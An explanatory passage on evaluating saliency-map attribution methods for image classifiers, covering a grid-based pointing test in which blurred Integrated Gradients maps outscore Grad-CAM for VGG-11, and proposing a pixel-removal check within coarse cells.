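Blurring a sharp map may even raise its score. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) put four photos of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and measured how much of the positive heat fell on the photo of the class being explained. They tested Integrated Gradients, which averages the pixel gradients over steps from a blank image to the photo. For VGG-11, these maps scored higher than last-layer Grad-CAM after they were blurred with a window 257 pixels wide, on a grid image 448 pixels wide. A longer version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic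 Evaluations* (2023), offers an explanation based on a related method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. In a network like VGG-11, these products add up to the class score, apart from some constants. Blurring adds up the positive and negative contributions in a neighbourhood, which shows more clearly what that neighbourhood contributes. The pixel-level maps therefore contained information about the network, but only in their regional totals, and a viewer could not have trusted the individual pixels.

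A more direct version of this check compares pixels within the same coarse cells. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 1,024 pixels, and the coarse map gives them all a single value. One copy of the photo has the 256 pixels that the sharpened map marks as hottest removed from each hot cell, and a second copy has the 256 coldest removed from the same cells. The coarse map can't account for any difference between the two copies, so if the network's confidence drops clearly more on the first, the added detail has located something the network uses. A third copy, with the 256 strongest edge pixels removed from each cell, shows whether an edge detector would have found it too.
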